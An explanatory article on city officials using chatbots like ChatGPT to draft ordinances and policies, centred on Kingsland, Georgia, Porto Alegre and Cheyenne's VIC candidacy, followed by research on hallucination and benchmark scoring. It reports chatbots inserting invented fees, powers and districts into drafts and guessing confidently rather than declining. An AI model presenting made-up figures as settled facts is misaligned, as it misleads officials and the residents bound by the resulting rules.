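# Using a general-purpose chatbot to make binding decisions for a city: reliability and accountability

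## What it means for a chatbot to make a city's decisions

A general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot, uses a large language model (a program that generates text) to converse with users. Its maker sells it for any task, and nobody designed or tested it for a particular public decision. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, city officials have used these chatbots to reword emails, summarize meetings, research policy, draft ordinances and set fees, often without telling residents. In 2024, a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promised to let a chatbot decide everything.

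How much a chatbot's mistake matters depends on how the city uses the answer. A mistake in a fee schedule makes people pay the wrong amount until somebody notices, whereas one in a birthday greeting is just embarrassing.

### Binding decisions and who takes them

A binding decision is an act of a public body that changes someone's rights, duties or money. Examples include ordinances (laws that a city passes for its own territory), permits, fees, bans, benefits and contract awards. A mayor's speech or a staff memo is not a binding decision, though a memo may in practice settle what the council later votes for.

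State law and the city's charter, its founding document, determine who can make binding decisions, and the arrangement varies by city. In a typical American city, the elected council passes ordinances and adopts the budget. The mayor may have a vote on the council, a veto over it, or little more than the job of chairing its meetings. Many councils hire a manager, who runs the departments, signs smaller contracts and brings drafts to the council. Appointed boards rule on narrower matters, such as exceptions to zoning rules, and individual officers, such as building officials, issue permits under powers given to them by ordinance.

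The Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens* describes an ordinary example from Statesboro, Georgia. An appointed planning commission had unanimously recommended rules that would have allowed data centers on sites of up to 200 acres. A second city commission and some council members then suggested changes. After hearing from residents, the council voted 3–1 for a version with a 50-acre limit, and the city manager explained that any project would still need a special permit from the mayor and council. Only the council's vote was binding, but commissioners, staff and council members had all helped shape the text before then, and an official can use a chatbot at any of those stages.

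### How a chatbot produces an answer

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The chatbot picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The pick is usually partly random, weighted by the probabilities, which is called sampling. A 500-word answer takes several hundred such picks.

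Suppose an official asks a chatbot for a permit ordinance, and it has written "Applicants must file at least". The model might give "30" a high probability, "14" a lower one and "60" the lowest of the three, because ordinances of this kind tend to contain those numbers. Any of them would look right on the page, but the model can produce one without anyone having checked how long the city's permit office needs. Kevin Park, a council member in Santa Clara, California, who has worked as an engineer at AI companies, told San José Spotlight, in a story that Local News Matters republished, that "AI is not trying to answer the question" but gives "the most likely response," which depends on its training.

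The probabilities depend on four kinds of material.

A chatbot's developer trains the model on a very large body of text and then adjusts it, with examples and ratings, so that it follows instructions and answers questions helpfully. The training text stops at a cutoff date, so it doesn't include ordinances the city council passed later. Even the older parts of a small city's code may be only a tiny share of the text.

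A chatbot's answers can also depend on hidden instructions, which the provider (the company that offers the chatbot) or someone who has customized it places ahead of the user's first message. The user normally doesn't see them. Wolfson (2024) reported in *Meet VIC, Wyoming's First AI Candidate Running For Cheyenne Mayor* that the man behind the Cheyenne candidacy told his bot to have a sense of humor, to be skeptical of lofty proposals and never to change its votes. A resident who argued with the bot about a vote would have been arguing against the last instruction without knowing it existed.

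The input also includes the conversation so far, within the model's limits, and any document the user uploads. This lets a user correct a chatbot partway through, but corrections don't always hold. One city employee in Washington state, frustrated after repeated mistakes, typed in capitals that the chatbot should print in its memory an order to use only the city's official website. Such an order only adds text to the input. It makes compliant answers more likely, but the software doesn't enforce it as a rule, so the chatbot can still give answers that ignore it.

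Many chatbots can search the web and add the passages they find to the model's input. This can supply facts newer than the model's training data, if the search finds the right page. If it doesn't, the model still generates text from the patterns it learned in training.

The city's current law can affect the chatbot's answer only if it was in the training data, someone supplies it, or a search finds it. An official reading the answer usually can't tell which of these happened.

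### Four degrees of delegation

Officials can hand over more or less of a decision to a chatbot. They can ask it to word a decision they have already made, ask it for facts or advice, have it draft the substance of a rule, or let it decide.

Wording is the most common use and the most harmless. In Everett, Washington, a staff member asked ChatGPT to rewrite a letter in the mayor's voice to sound more collaborative and less aggressive. The city had already decided what to say, and anyone who knew the letter's purpose could check the result in a minute. Legal text needs more care, because a rewrite meant only to make the prose smoother can change "shall" to "may", which turns a duty into an option.

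Advice is harder to check. At a public meeting on February 11, 2025, Santa Clara council member Kelly Cox acknowledged that she had used ChatGPT to look for holes in contracts for the 2026 World Cup games. A month later, Mayor Lisa Gillmor, who had used ChatGPT to research possible competitors to the merchandise company Fanatics, said she "loved" it. Council members normally get such information from city employees, but they are free to look elsewhere. Council member Suds Jain told San José Spotlight, in a story that Local News Matters republished, that he saw little difference between using ChatGPT and searching on Google, which he does during meetings.

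Chatbots and search engines can both return bad information, and nobody proposes banning search engines from the council chamber. But a search engine returns pages with authors and addresses, while a chatbot may return a finished paragraph whose origin the reader can't see. Park worried about officials who don't know enough about a subject to judge whether the response is accurate, who are also the officials with the most reason to ask. Mindy Romero of the University of Southern California's Center for Inclusive Democracy raised the question of whether the chatbot's information adds to what staff provide or replaces it. A lawyer on the city's payroll still reads the contract if the chatbot only adds to staff work, but possibly nobody does if it replaces that work.

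The best-known case of drafting comes from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. In 2023 the councilman Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a municipal law that would stop the water department from charging property owners for a new meter after a theft. His prompt was 289 characters long according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). Scottish Legal News' *Brazil* gives a length of about 250 characters and reports that the result took 15 seconds. The bill combined Rosário's own idea with suggestions from ChatGPT. According to Jeantet and Savarese's Associated Press report, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT*, he put it before his colleagues unchanged and without telling them where it came from. All 36 council members approved it in October, according to Business Insider, and the mayor signed it. It took effect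 on November 23, and six days later Rosário disclosed how he had made it.

To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers* describes the law as deliberately boring, a measure that Rosário calculated would pass easily. He also told the Associated Press, in a report that Fox News carried, that the council would never have voted on the proposal if he had revealed its origin beforehand. The measure was popular and narrow, with a clear aim, which made it about as easy a test as a city could set. The unanimous vote also does not show how the council would have treated a text that it knew to be machine-made.

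The council formally made the decision, but the aim was Rosário's and ChatGPT wrote the detailed terms. The 36 people who made those terms binding had no particular reason to look harder than usual at a dull bill about water meters. In Statesboro, by contrast, the maximum size of a data center shrank to a quarter of the original proposal between the first recommendation and the final vote. A council can approve a draft unchanged because the draft is good or because nobody examined it, and the vote count doesn't show which. The question of who decides has since come up in the United States. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reported on a city manager in Kingsland, Georgia, who used ChatGPT to write laws for some 20,000 residents.

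For a chatbot that decides outright, with no official judging the result, there is only a campaign promise.

### VIC, the chatbot that ran for mayor

Victor Miller worked at the library in Cheyenne, a city of just under 65,000 people. In 2024 the city's attorney told him that he could not file a public records request anonymously. The state ombudsman agreed with Miller that no Wyoming law forbade it. Miller concluded that software with access to the whole legal code would not make policies that broke the law, and he built a customized version of ChatGPT named VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen, to run for mayor.

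Miller would hold the office in name. He called himself VIC's "meat avatar," the human body that would sign papers and sit in meetings while the chatbot made the choices. He planned to feed it constituents' emails, meeting records and the documents attached to each council agenda, and to keep a camera on his laptop to prove he was following its output. He promised to let it do "100% of the voting," but the promise could cover only a mayor's powers, which on the council meant the mayor's own vote.

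Miller's argument had some force. In WRTV's *Wyoming man tries making AI mayor of Cheyenne*, he said that the papers for one council meeting ran to 422 pages and that he doubted the people voting had read them. Part-time councils do struggle to read everything, and a language model can process that much text quickly. It also has no donors or old grudges in city hall. But Miller concluded that he should defer to the model entirely. "I would never second-guess the product that I have," he said, adding that to disagree he would need to read the documents himself and then have the arrogance to think himself more intelligent than the machine. Under that plan, nobody would have been able to notice a mistake.

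Patrick Collins, the incumbent mayor, answered with the example of a downtown parking garage that people in Cheyenne felt was unsafe at night. The data didn't support them, Collins told Wolfson, but the city was putting in emergency call boxes anyway because it wanted people to feel safe enough to use the garage. Someone could instruct a chatbot to give weight to residents' fears, but whoever wrote that instruction would then be making the political choice.

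Miller said that he would have no more influence over VIC than any other resident of Cheyenne. It's hard to see how that could have been true, since he wrote the standing instructions, chose which documents went in and phrased the questions. OpenAI had influence too. A software update changed VIC's voice from a man's to a woman's, which was harmless in itself, but the change came from the company's engineers and not from Miller or any voter. When a reporter asked about the lack of a human touch, VIC replied that a team of human collaborators, led by Miller, would always be present in decision making. Miller rejected this and said that VIC was "humble bragging."

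Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected to the candidacy in June. He told Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, that state law requires a candidate to be a "qualified elector," which means a real person. He also objected that Miller had filed as "Vic" instead of under his full name. In July the Laramie County clerk, Debra Lee, announced that VIC was not a registered voter, could not run, and did not appear on the official ballot. Miller did appear, because he met the requirements. The officials settled that software could not be the candidate, but left open the separate legal question of whether a properly elected human mayor may vote however a chatbot tells him to.

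OpenAI had already taken action against the bot in June, when a spokesperson said it had violated the company's policies against political campaigning. Those policies did not address the plan to govern by chatbot. Reports differ on what OpenAI did. CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported that OpenAI had shut down the tools of two AI candidates, while Cowboy State Daily found the bot still working, with access limited to Miller's own account. Thier reported that OpenAI cut off access and that Miller soon built a second version on the same service. These accounts may describe different moments. Any of these outcomes would have been awkward for a city that had come to rely on the bot, because a private company was able to restrict the mayor's decision-maker under its terms of use, at least for a time.

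Miller came in fourth in the nonpartisan primary on August 20, with 327 of the 11,036 votes that Thier counted for the mayoral race, or about 3%. Collins received 6,286. Miller conceded and announced an organization, the Rational Governance Alliance, to pursue the same idea.

VIC was only a proposal. It never cast a vote, set a fee or denied a permit, so the episode provides no evidence about whether a chatbot would run a city well or badly.

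### What city employees use chatbots for

Ordinary use is far less dramatic, and it is common. The newest national figures, from the polling company Gallup, are for the last quarter of 2025. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43% of American public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 17% in the second quarter of 2023. About half of those users, or 21% of all public employees, used it daily or several times a week. These figures cover all levels of government and all kinds of AI. A survey of 299 county employees in New York gives a closer measure of chatbot use in local government. The *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), from the state's association of counties (NYSAC), found that 63% used generative AI and that, of those users, 79% used ChatGPT.

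Small places appear to be more cautious. In a 2026 survey of Wisconsin city and village leaders, 49% of respondents used AI occasionally and 16% frequently, according to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026). Only 92 of 579 questionnaires came back, so the percentages are rough. Of the governments using AI, 58% used it only for internal help such as drafting emails, and 2% applied it to large and complex problems.

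Unlike surveys, chat logs show what people type. Two newsrooms in Washington state, KNKX and Cascade PBS, asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages, mainly from Bellingham and Everett, which answered fastest. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) reports that most of the requests were mundane, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarizing notes, and softening the tone of emails. Others were much closer to binding decisions. Staff asked for evaluation matrixes for contracts, summaries of court cases and legislation, and feedback on policies. One Everett employee uploaded a draft tenant protection ordinance and asked which policy questions the city should consider.

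The logs also show that one degree of delegation can be hard to separate from the next. A staff member had ChatGPT sort the public comments on Everett's draft comprehensive plan, which sets out the city's future development. ChatGPT put 29 comments into a "high growth" group and described significant concern about the pace of building, but the staff member looked at the comments and found them broadly supportive of more housing. Although the task was only to summarize, if the summary had gone to the council unchecked, the council would have read the opposite of what those residents had written.

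Everett's IT department told employees in July 2024 to label AI-generated material that they released to outside audiences for public policy decisions, and state guidance was similar. None of the records that Sanford reviewed carried a label. ChatGPT wrote the whole of one letter from a three-sentence prompt. In it, Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, urged a member of Congress to support a bill on police drones. The logs probably understate chatbot use, since they included no chats by elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, said that she had used ChatGPT and Claude in her role without logging in, so no history remained.

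Everett's council later approved updates to the comprehensive plan that contained large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text and analysis. Staff had caught repeated mistakes, and the published documents don't appear to contain factual errors. Franklin said of this kind of document, "It goes through so many people that it doesn't cause me any concern."

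## Kingsland, Georgia: a city manager's 1,974 ChatGPT sessions

Kingsland, Georgia, has fewer staff than Everett to catch mistakes before a document reaches the council. Lee Spell, its city manager since 2014, often does work that a larger city would give to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. He told Steven Hsieh, who reported the case for Transformer, that ChatGPT let him hand off grunt work and spend more time in the field.

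Hsieh had sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for the chatbot sessions behind their laws. Some refused, many were still searching when he published in November 2026, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Spell, Kingsland's city manager, sent an export of his ChatGPT history, with 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. He was unusually forthcoming, so the case can't show how common his habits are. He may rely on ChatGPT more than other city managers do, or he may just have been more willing to show it.

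The export contains Spell's prompts and ChatGPT's responses, but not phone calls, meetings or any edits he made elsewhere. Someone at city hall may therefore have later discussed a reason for a figure that first appeared in a chatbot's draft. Spell used a free account, and OpenAI usually reserves its most advanced reasoning models for paying customers. A stronger model might have written better drafts, but someone would still have had to give it Kingsland's inspection fee.

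According to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, Spell went from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several chats almost every weekday by the spring of 2025. At first he mostly had ChatGPT correct his emails, but he also asked it for whole documents, including the city's policy under the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which it generated in about 15 seconds in April 2024. In November 2025 he typed "Write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland," referring to a federal law against discrimination, and the council adopted the result 4–0 four days later. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) reports that the adopted policy differed from ChatGPT's draft only in the contact details.

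Bellingham's staff edited ChatGPT's output more heavily for a nonbinding letter supporting a grant application. About half its sentences fully or partly matched ChatGPT's output, according to HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

### The data center ordinance

In late 2025 Spell heard talk of a possible data center. Kingsland had no building standards for one, and he wanted rules in place on energy, water and the environment. He found regulations that planners had proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta, and gave them to ChatGPT. On December 23 he wrote, "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute.

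The prompt left out how large a data center Kingsland would accept and how much water it could spare. DeKalb's text supplied most of the answers, which people had worked on for months. In a January 2026 revision, DeKalb County (2026) says its planners consulted the county's water department, the power company, a regional commission, data center developers and the public. Five community councils considered the proposal in August and again in October 2025, when four asked for more time. The planning commission put off its vote in September and recommended approval in November.

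Spell's prompt came a month before that revision, so comparing it with Kingsland's ordinance is inexact, but many figures match. Both texts keep data centers 500 feet from residential land, or 300 feet in some places beside a major road. Both require a 100-foot buffer next to non-industrial property and generally cap buildings at 75 feet. Both also limit noise at the property line to 65 decibels by day and 55 at night, and require closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water.

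DeKalb's revision allows 10 hours of backup generator tests a month, between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., while Kingsland's ordinance allowed 8 hours a month for each site, between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Transformer attributes the generator rules and the water and noise standards to ChatGPT, whereas Tom's Hardware traces the noise limits and the closed-loop rule to DeKalb. Both accounts can be right if ChatGPT reworded rules whose substance came from DeKalb's planners.

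Spell officially submitted the ordinance, and Kingsland's council passed it 3–0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, one council member said, "I don't know who put it together, but that's really good work on that." According to AI Governance Institute, nobody told the council before the vote that ChatGPT had written the ordinance, and the city had no documented policy on AI.

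The ordinance allowed data centers of 100,000 square feet or more only in "Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial zoning districts," and only with a special permit. But Kingsland's code has no Heavy Industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). DeKalb's code has one, called M-2, and ChatGPT had kept DeKalb's districts when it put Kingsland's name on the ordinance. The one-line prompt did not list Kingsland's districts.

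The mistake might have mattered little in practice, because the rule would still have confined the largest data centers to Light Industrial land. Someone adapting DeKalb's draft by hand could have copied the same error. Comparing the text with Kingsland's zoning code would have revealed it, but apparently nobody did so in the 76 days between the prompt and the vote.

A clause on cooling was more serious. It let the city manager approve an alternative to a closed-loop system if an engineer certified that the alternative would save as much water. Kingsland typically gives that kind of power to its planning commission or council, according to Tom's Hardware. DeKalb's January revision states the closed-loop rule without this exception. Spell, the city manager, hadn't asked for the power in his opening prompt. A council member could easily have taken the clause for a technical detail and missed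 that it gave him the final decision on a data center's water.

Kingsland had also borrowed from a draft. By June, DeKalb's planners had increased the required distance between data centers and residential property from 500 to 750 feet. WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026) reports that the county commission then unanimously rejected the regulations on June 23, after about a year of debate.

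### The missing hearing and the repeal

Eleven days after Kingsland's vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone land for an industrial park that would allow data centers. Lee (2026) reported in *The Tide* that the site covered nearly 700 acres along Interstate 95 and that Tovey wanted it zoned Light Industrial. The new ordinance allowed the largest data centers in that district.

In April, Spell met Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper. She told him the council had passed the ordinance without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Later that day, after softening a draft email to her once, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law."

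This prompt drew more attention than anything else in the logs. It shows that Spell worried about how the omission looked, but it doesn't prove that he thought the city had broken the law. He told Transformer that a hearing may not have been necessary, because the ordinance didn't explicitly amend the zoning code. DeKalb's draft did amend the county's zoning code, and the county's agenda marked it for a public hearing, whereas Spell had asked for "a new ordinance." Kingsland's text still specified which districts could have data centers and how far they had to be from homes, and skipping a hearing can give a court grounds to strike down such rules.

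Spell had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a text, and working out the steps for adopting it was his job, so it would be unfair to blame ChatGPT alone for the missing hearing. But a land-use lawyer given the same assignment would probably have mentioned the hearing without being asked. Spell was using ChatGPT for work such a lawyer might have done, and he didn't get that warning in time.

By the start of May the rezoning request had become a local controversy. Captain William Dull, commander of the nearby Naval Submarine Base Kings Bay, asked the mayor in a letter to postpone the matter and raised concerns about the aquifers, the electric grid and the base's operations (The Current GA, *Florida businessman suspends data center plans in Camden County*, 2026). Tovey withdrew his request on May 4, hours before the planning board was due to meet.

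Around the same time, the city published a notice about the ordinance itself. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) quotes its statement that "more work needs to be done," including on how the ordinance fitted the city's zoning rules. In the notice, Spell apologized for an "unintentional procedural oversight," and the city proposed to suspend the ordinance for 90 days but maintained that it had advertised the ordinance properly. According to Tom's Hardware, ChatGPT drafted Spell's apology too, and he asked it, "does this look AI created?"

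Spell also recommended a moratorium, according to The Current GA's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026). On May 11 the council went beyond the suspension, rescinding the ordinance 4–0 and refusing data center applications for 365 days. The council had passed the ordinance, Kingsland's first data center rules, nine weeks earlier, and rescinding it left the city with none. Kingsland will probably need new rules, since Tovey has continued to promote the site and announced October public meetings about it.

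The repeal shows that a city can undo a bad ordinance quickly, but it came after Floore noticed a missing hearing and residents and the Navy objected to a data center. The chat logs became public only in November, so the use of ChatGPT played no visible part in the repeal. If Kingsland had held the hearing and no developer had applied, the nonexistent district and the manager's power over cooling might still be in the code.

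### How "yes" added fees to the water ordinance

Backflow is water that runs backward from a customer's pipes into the public supply, and cities regulate the devices that prevent it. In October 2025 Spell sent ChatGPT a one-sentence request for a backflow ordinance. The Uruguayan newspaper El País reports that ChatGPT wrote a draft, then offered a fuller version with definitions and a transition plan. Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later, according to Tom's Hardware. He answered "yes" again when ChatGPT offered a companion resolution to set fees and inspection deadlines, and again when it offered a guide for city staff and water customers.

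The whole session took three minutes. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word.

Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, said he had read the ordinance before it went to the council. When Hsieh asked him about a $50 inspection fee, Gaddy didn't recognize it. He also said a $25 annual fee for registering each device was an error, because owners were supposed to pay it only once.

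Spell first asked ChatGPT for one ordinance. After he accepted three offers of further work, it had also produced the fees, the deadlines and the instructions for staff. Each time, he could delegate more with a single word, but to decline or change an offer, he would have had to stop and think about what the new document should contain.

When ChatGPT offers to draft a fee resolution and the user replies "Yes," the user hasn't said what the city should charge, so the model supplies an amount. If ChatGPT had left the amount blank, somebody would have had to ask Gaddy. Once the draft contained a dollar figure, a reader could reasonably assume that somebody had already asked Gaddy.

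The offers could still be useful. A backflow program needs inspection deadlines, and a good city attorney might also have suggested a fee resolution. But the attorney would normally have asked the water department for the amounts before writing them down. Spell had two weeks before the vote to do the same. The logs can't show whether he tried, but Gaddy's answers suggest that any check he made didn't work.

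Tom's Hardware connects Spell's quick acceptances with a change in the product. GPT-5 became his default model in August 2025, after OpenAI's tuning had made ChatGPT more proactive about proposing the next step. The timing fits, since the backflow session came two months later. But one person's history isn't enough to separate the effect of a new model from that of habit. Spell was already using ChatGPT almost every weekday that spring, and he had accepted a complete personnel policy from it more than a year before.

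### What ChatGPT drafted and what it decided

El País argues that drafting a law is separate from deciding what it should do, and that setting a fee, fixing a distance or giving an official a power is part of deciding. The Kingsland texts contain several such choices, and the evidence about where they came from varies.

| Choice | What the text provided | What is known about its origin |
|---|---|---|
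| Backflow inspection fee | $50 | In the package that ChatGPT drafted; the water superintendent didn't recognize it |
| Backflow registration fee | $25 a year for each device | In the same package; the superintendent said it should be a one-time charge |
| Generator tests at data centers | 8 hours a month, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | Transformer attributes the testing rules to ChatGPT; DeKalb's January revision has different limits |
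| Exception to closed-loop cooling | The city manager may approve an alternative | Absent from DeKalb's January revision |
| Data center noise | 65 decibels by day, 55 at night | DeKalb's draft |
| Small homes | At least 152 meters (about 500 feet) from existing single-family subdivisions | In ChatGPT's draft; Spell couldn't recall whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance |

The noise limits are the easiest to explain. Kingsland may have adopted them without much thought, but planners in DeKalb chose them after consulting other people, and a resident could ask those planners why. There is nobody to ask about the distance for small homes. Spell may have chosen it himself, and sensibly, but if he can't remember doing so, he can't explain to a landowner why 400 feet wouldn't be acceptable.

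Spell was blunter about a resolution that suspended apartment construction. When Hsieh asked him the reason for one of its decisions, Spell replied, according to El País, that Hsieh would have to ask GPT. Spell may have been joking, but asking GPT wouldn't help, because a chatbot can generate a plausible reason for a rule whether or not anyone considered that reason when the city adopted the rule.

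El País' distinction between drafting and deciding is useful, but a city can't simply leave the drafting to a chatbot and keep the decisions, because drafting involves decisions. An ordinance on data centers must set a noise limit, and a fee resolution must set an amount. An official who doesn't make those choices has to take them from another source. In Kingsland, they came partly from another county's draft and partly from ChatGPT.

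### Spell's defense

After Hsieh showed him evidence that ChatGPT had written entire ordinances, Spell replied, "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review." He also said that ChatGPT was "not running the city" and that if it produced something that met his needs without editing, the city would use it as written.

Spell has a point about unedited text. Rewording a sound draft just to leave a human mark on it would waste time, so a lack of edits doesn't prove that nobody read it. The backflow ordinance supports his claim about review, since Gaddy did read it. But Gaddy was the best person to judge the fees, and the package still passed with one fee he didn't recognize and another he considered wrong. He may have read the ordinance but not the fee resolution, or he may have missed the numbers. Researchers have found that people often miss errors in a machine's output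 even when they are supposed to check it. In either case, Spell could truthfully say that a human had reviewed the ordinance, even though water customers still faced the wrong charge.

The data center ordinance is a weaker example for Spell. He submitted it, and three council members voted for it after one had praised the work. None of them removed its reference to a district that Kingsland reportedly doesn't have. Somebody may have noticed and thought it harmless, but the city later conceded in a notice that the ordinance's fit with its zoning rules needed more work.

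Spell's claim that ChatGPT isn't running Kingsland is better supported. He decided that the city needed data center rules, chose DeKalb's text as the model and put the result before the council. ChatGPT couldn't have done any of that from his free account. The council could have refused, and in May it repealed the rules it had passed. Under Victor Miller's plan in Cheyenne, by contrast, the mayor would have voted according to the chatbot's answers.

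However, Spell's answer is about who controlled the process, and the trouble in Kingsland was with particular terms in the documents, such as the requirement that an owner pay $25 each year. A manager can control every step and still not know why such a term is there.

Other cities may have the same problem. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees using AI output without reading it, reviewing it or adapting it to local conditions. She also said smaller governments feel pressure to keep up with cities that have already adopted AI. The problem is easiest to see in Kingsland because of Spell's logs, but even there the fee error surfaced only because a reporter went through the ordinance with the water superintendent, about a year after the council approved it.

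## Invented facts and sources

Kingsland's water superintendent didn't recognize the $50 inspection fee in ChatGPT's draft, but it became the actual fee once the council adopted it. A vote can't make a false statement of fact true in the same way. If a report cites a book that doesn't exist, the citation is still false after the council approves the report.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In the cases below, hallucinations appeared mostly in background material for decisions, such as research summaries, reference lists and risk assessments.

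### Why language models produce false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the autumn, when his birthday falls.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose that every statement in that text is true. Now imagine a second task: sorting a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible errors picked at random, into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting, because it assigns a probability to every text. One sets a cutoff and counts whatever lies above it as valid. If the model gives a false statement a probability above the cutoff, it has sorted that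 statement wrongly, and it will also sometimes write it. From this link Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term in brackets is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text, and the first stage of training tends to keep it small. If a model can't tell true from false at all for some kind of statement, it misclassifies half of those statements, as a coin toss would, and the formula puts its error rate close to 100%.

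Models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only if the date was in its training text, preferably many times. For facts of this kind, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing's estimate that when many items in a sample have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all.

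Cities produce many facts that appear in only one place. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives town meeting notes as an example of where such facts occur. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong because it appears so often in their training text, but they are more likely to get a small town's inspection fee wrong because it may appear in a single set of minutes.

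Books and articles don't fit this account so well. Authors advertise their work, so a title usually appears in many places, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the type of model could be to blame, since a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. References also look alike, so a model easily learns the order of author, year, title and publisher, and can fill it with a real professor, a real publisher and an invented title.

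The proof covers models after the first stage of training. Later adjustments aim partly to reduce false statements, so the formula doesn't give a finished chatbot's error rate. The proof also doesn't make hallucination inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but that a model can decline to answer.

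### Scoring that rewards guessing

Chatbots often guess instead of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine used this scoring, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

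The *Nature* article gives an example from SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and so made far fewer errors, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy.

The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

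p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.75. A wrong answer then costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* article.) An answer that is 90% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should give it. At 60% the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and "I don't know" is the better choice. At exactly 75% it makes no difference.

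An answer of "I don't know" usually does a city little harm, since somebody can call the water department, but a wrong figure may end up in an ordinance. A high confidence threshold for answering therefore makes sense, perhaps 0.9, at which a wrong answer loses 9 points. Ordinary accuracy scoring takes no points off for wrong answers, which is equivalent to a threshold of zero.

The remedy may not change the answers officials get from a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. Providers may also be reluctant to adopt the remedy, because people might abandon a chatbot that keeps declining to answer.

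Later work suggests that stating a threshold isn't enough either. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. Without a stated threshold, the model answered when its confidence was above about 39%. With one, it was somewhat too cautious because it gave its own confidence too little weight. A one-point increase in confidence offset an increase of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on scoring rules in open models, makes the point that a model can decline more often without following the rule it was given.

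Not every wrong answer is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also reproduce common human misconceptions. A penalty for guessing may do little to prevent errors that the model makes with high confidence. The paper also warns that an answer marked wrong isn't necessarily a hallucination, because the answer key may omit a valid variant.

### How often current models are wrong

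The *Nature* article reports SimpleQA scores for four leading models of 2025, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers below come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
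|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

One of the questions asks in which years General Santa Anna of Mexico was vice president, so the table doesn't show how likely an error is in a typical staff memo. It is more useful for comparing models. Gemini 3 Pro answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as Claude Opus 4.5, but the two gave wrong answers about equally often, because Claude declined to answer a third of the questions. The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude. It also removed some of each model's correct answers, which gives a developer who wants high accuracy scores a reason to leave it out.

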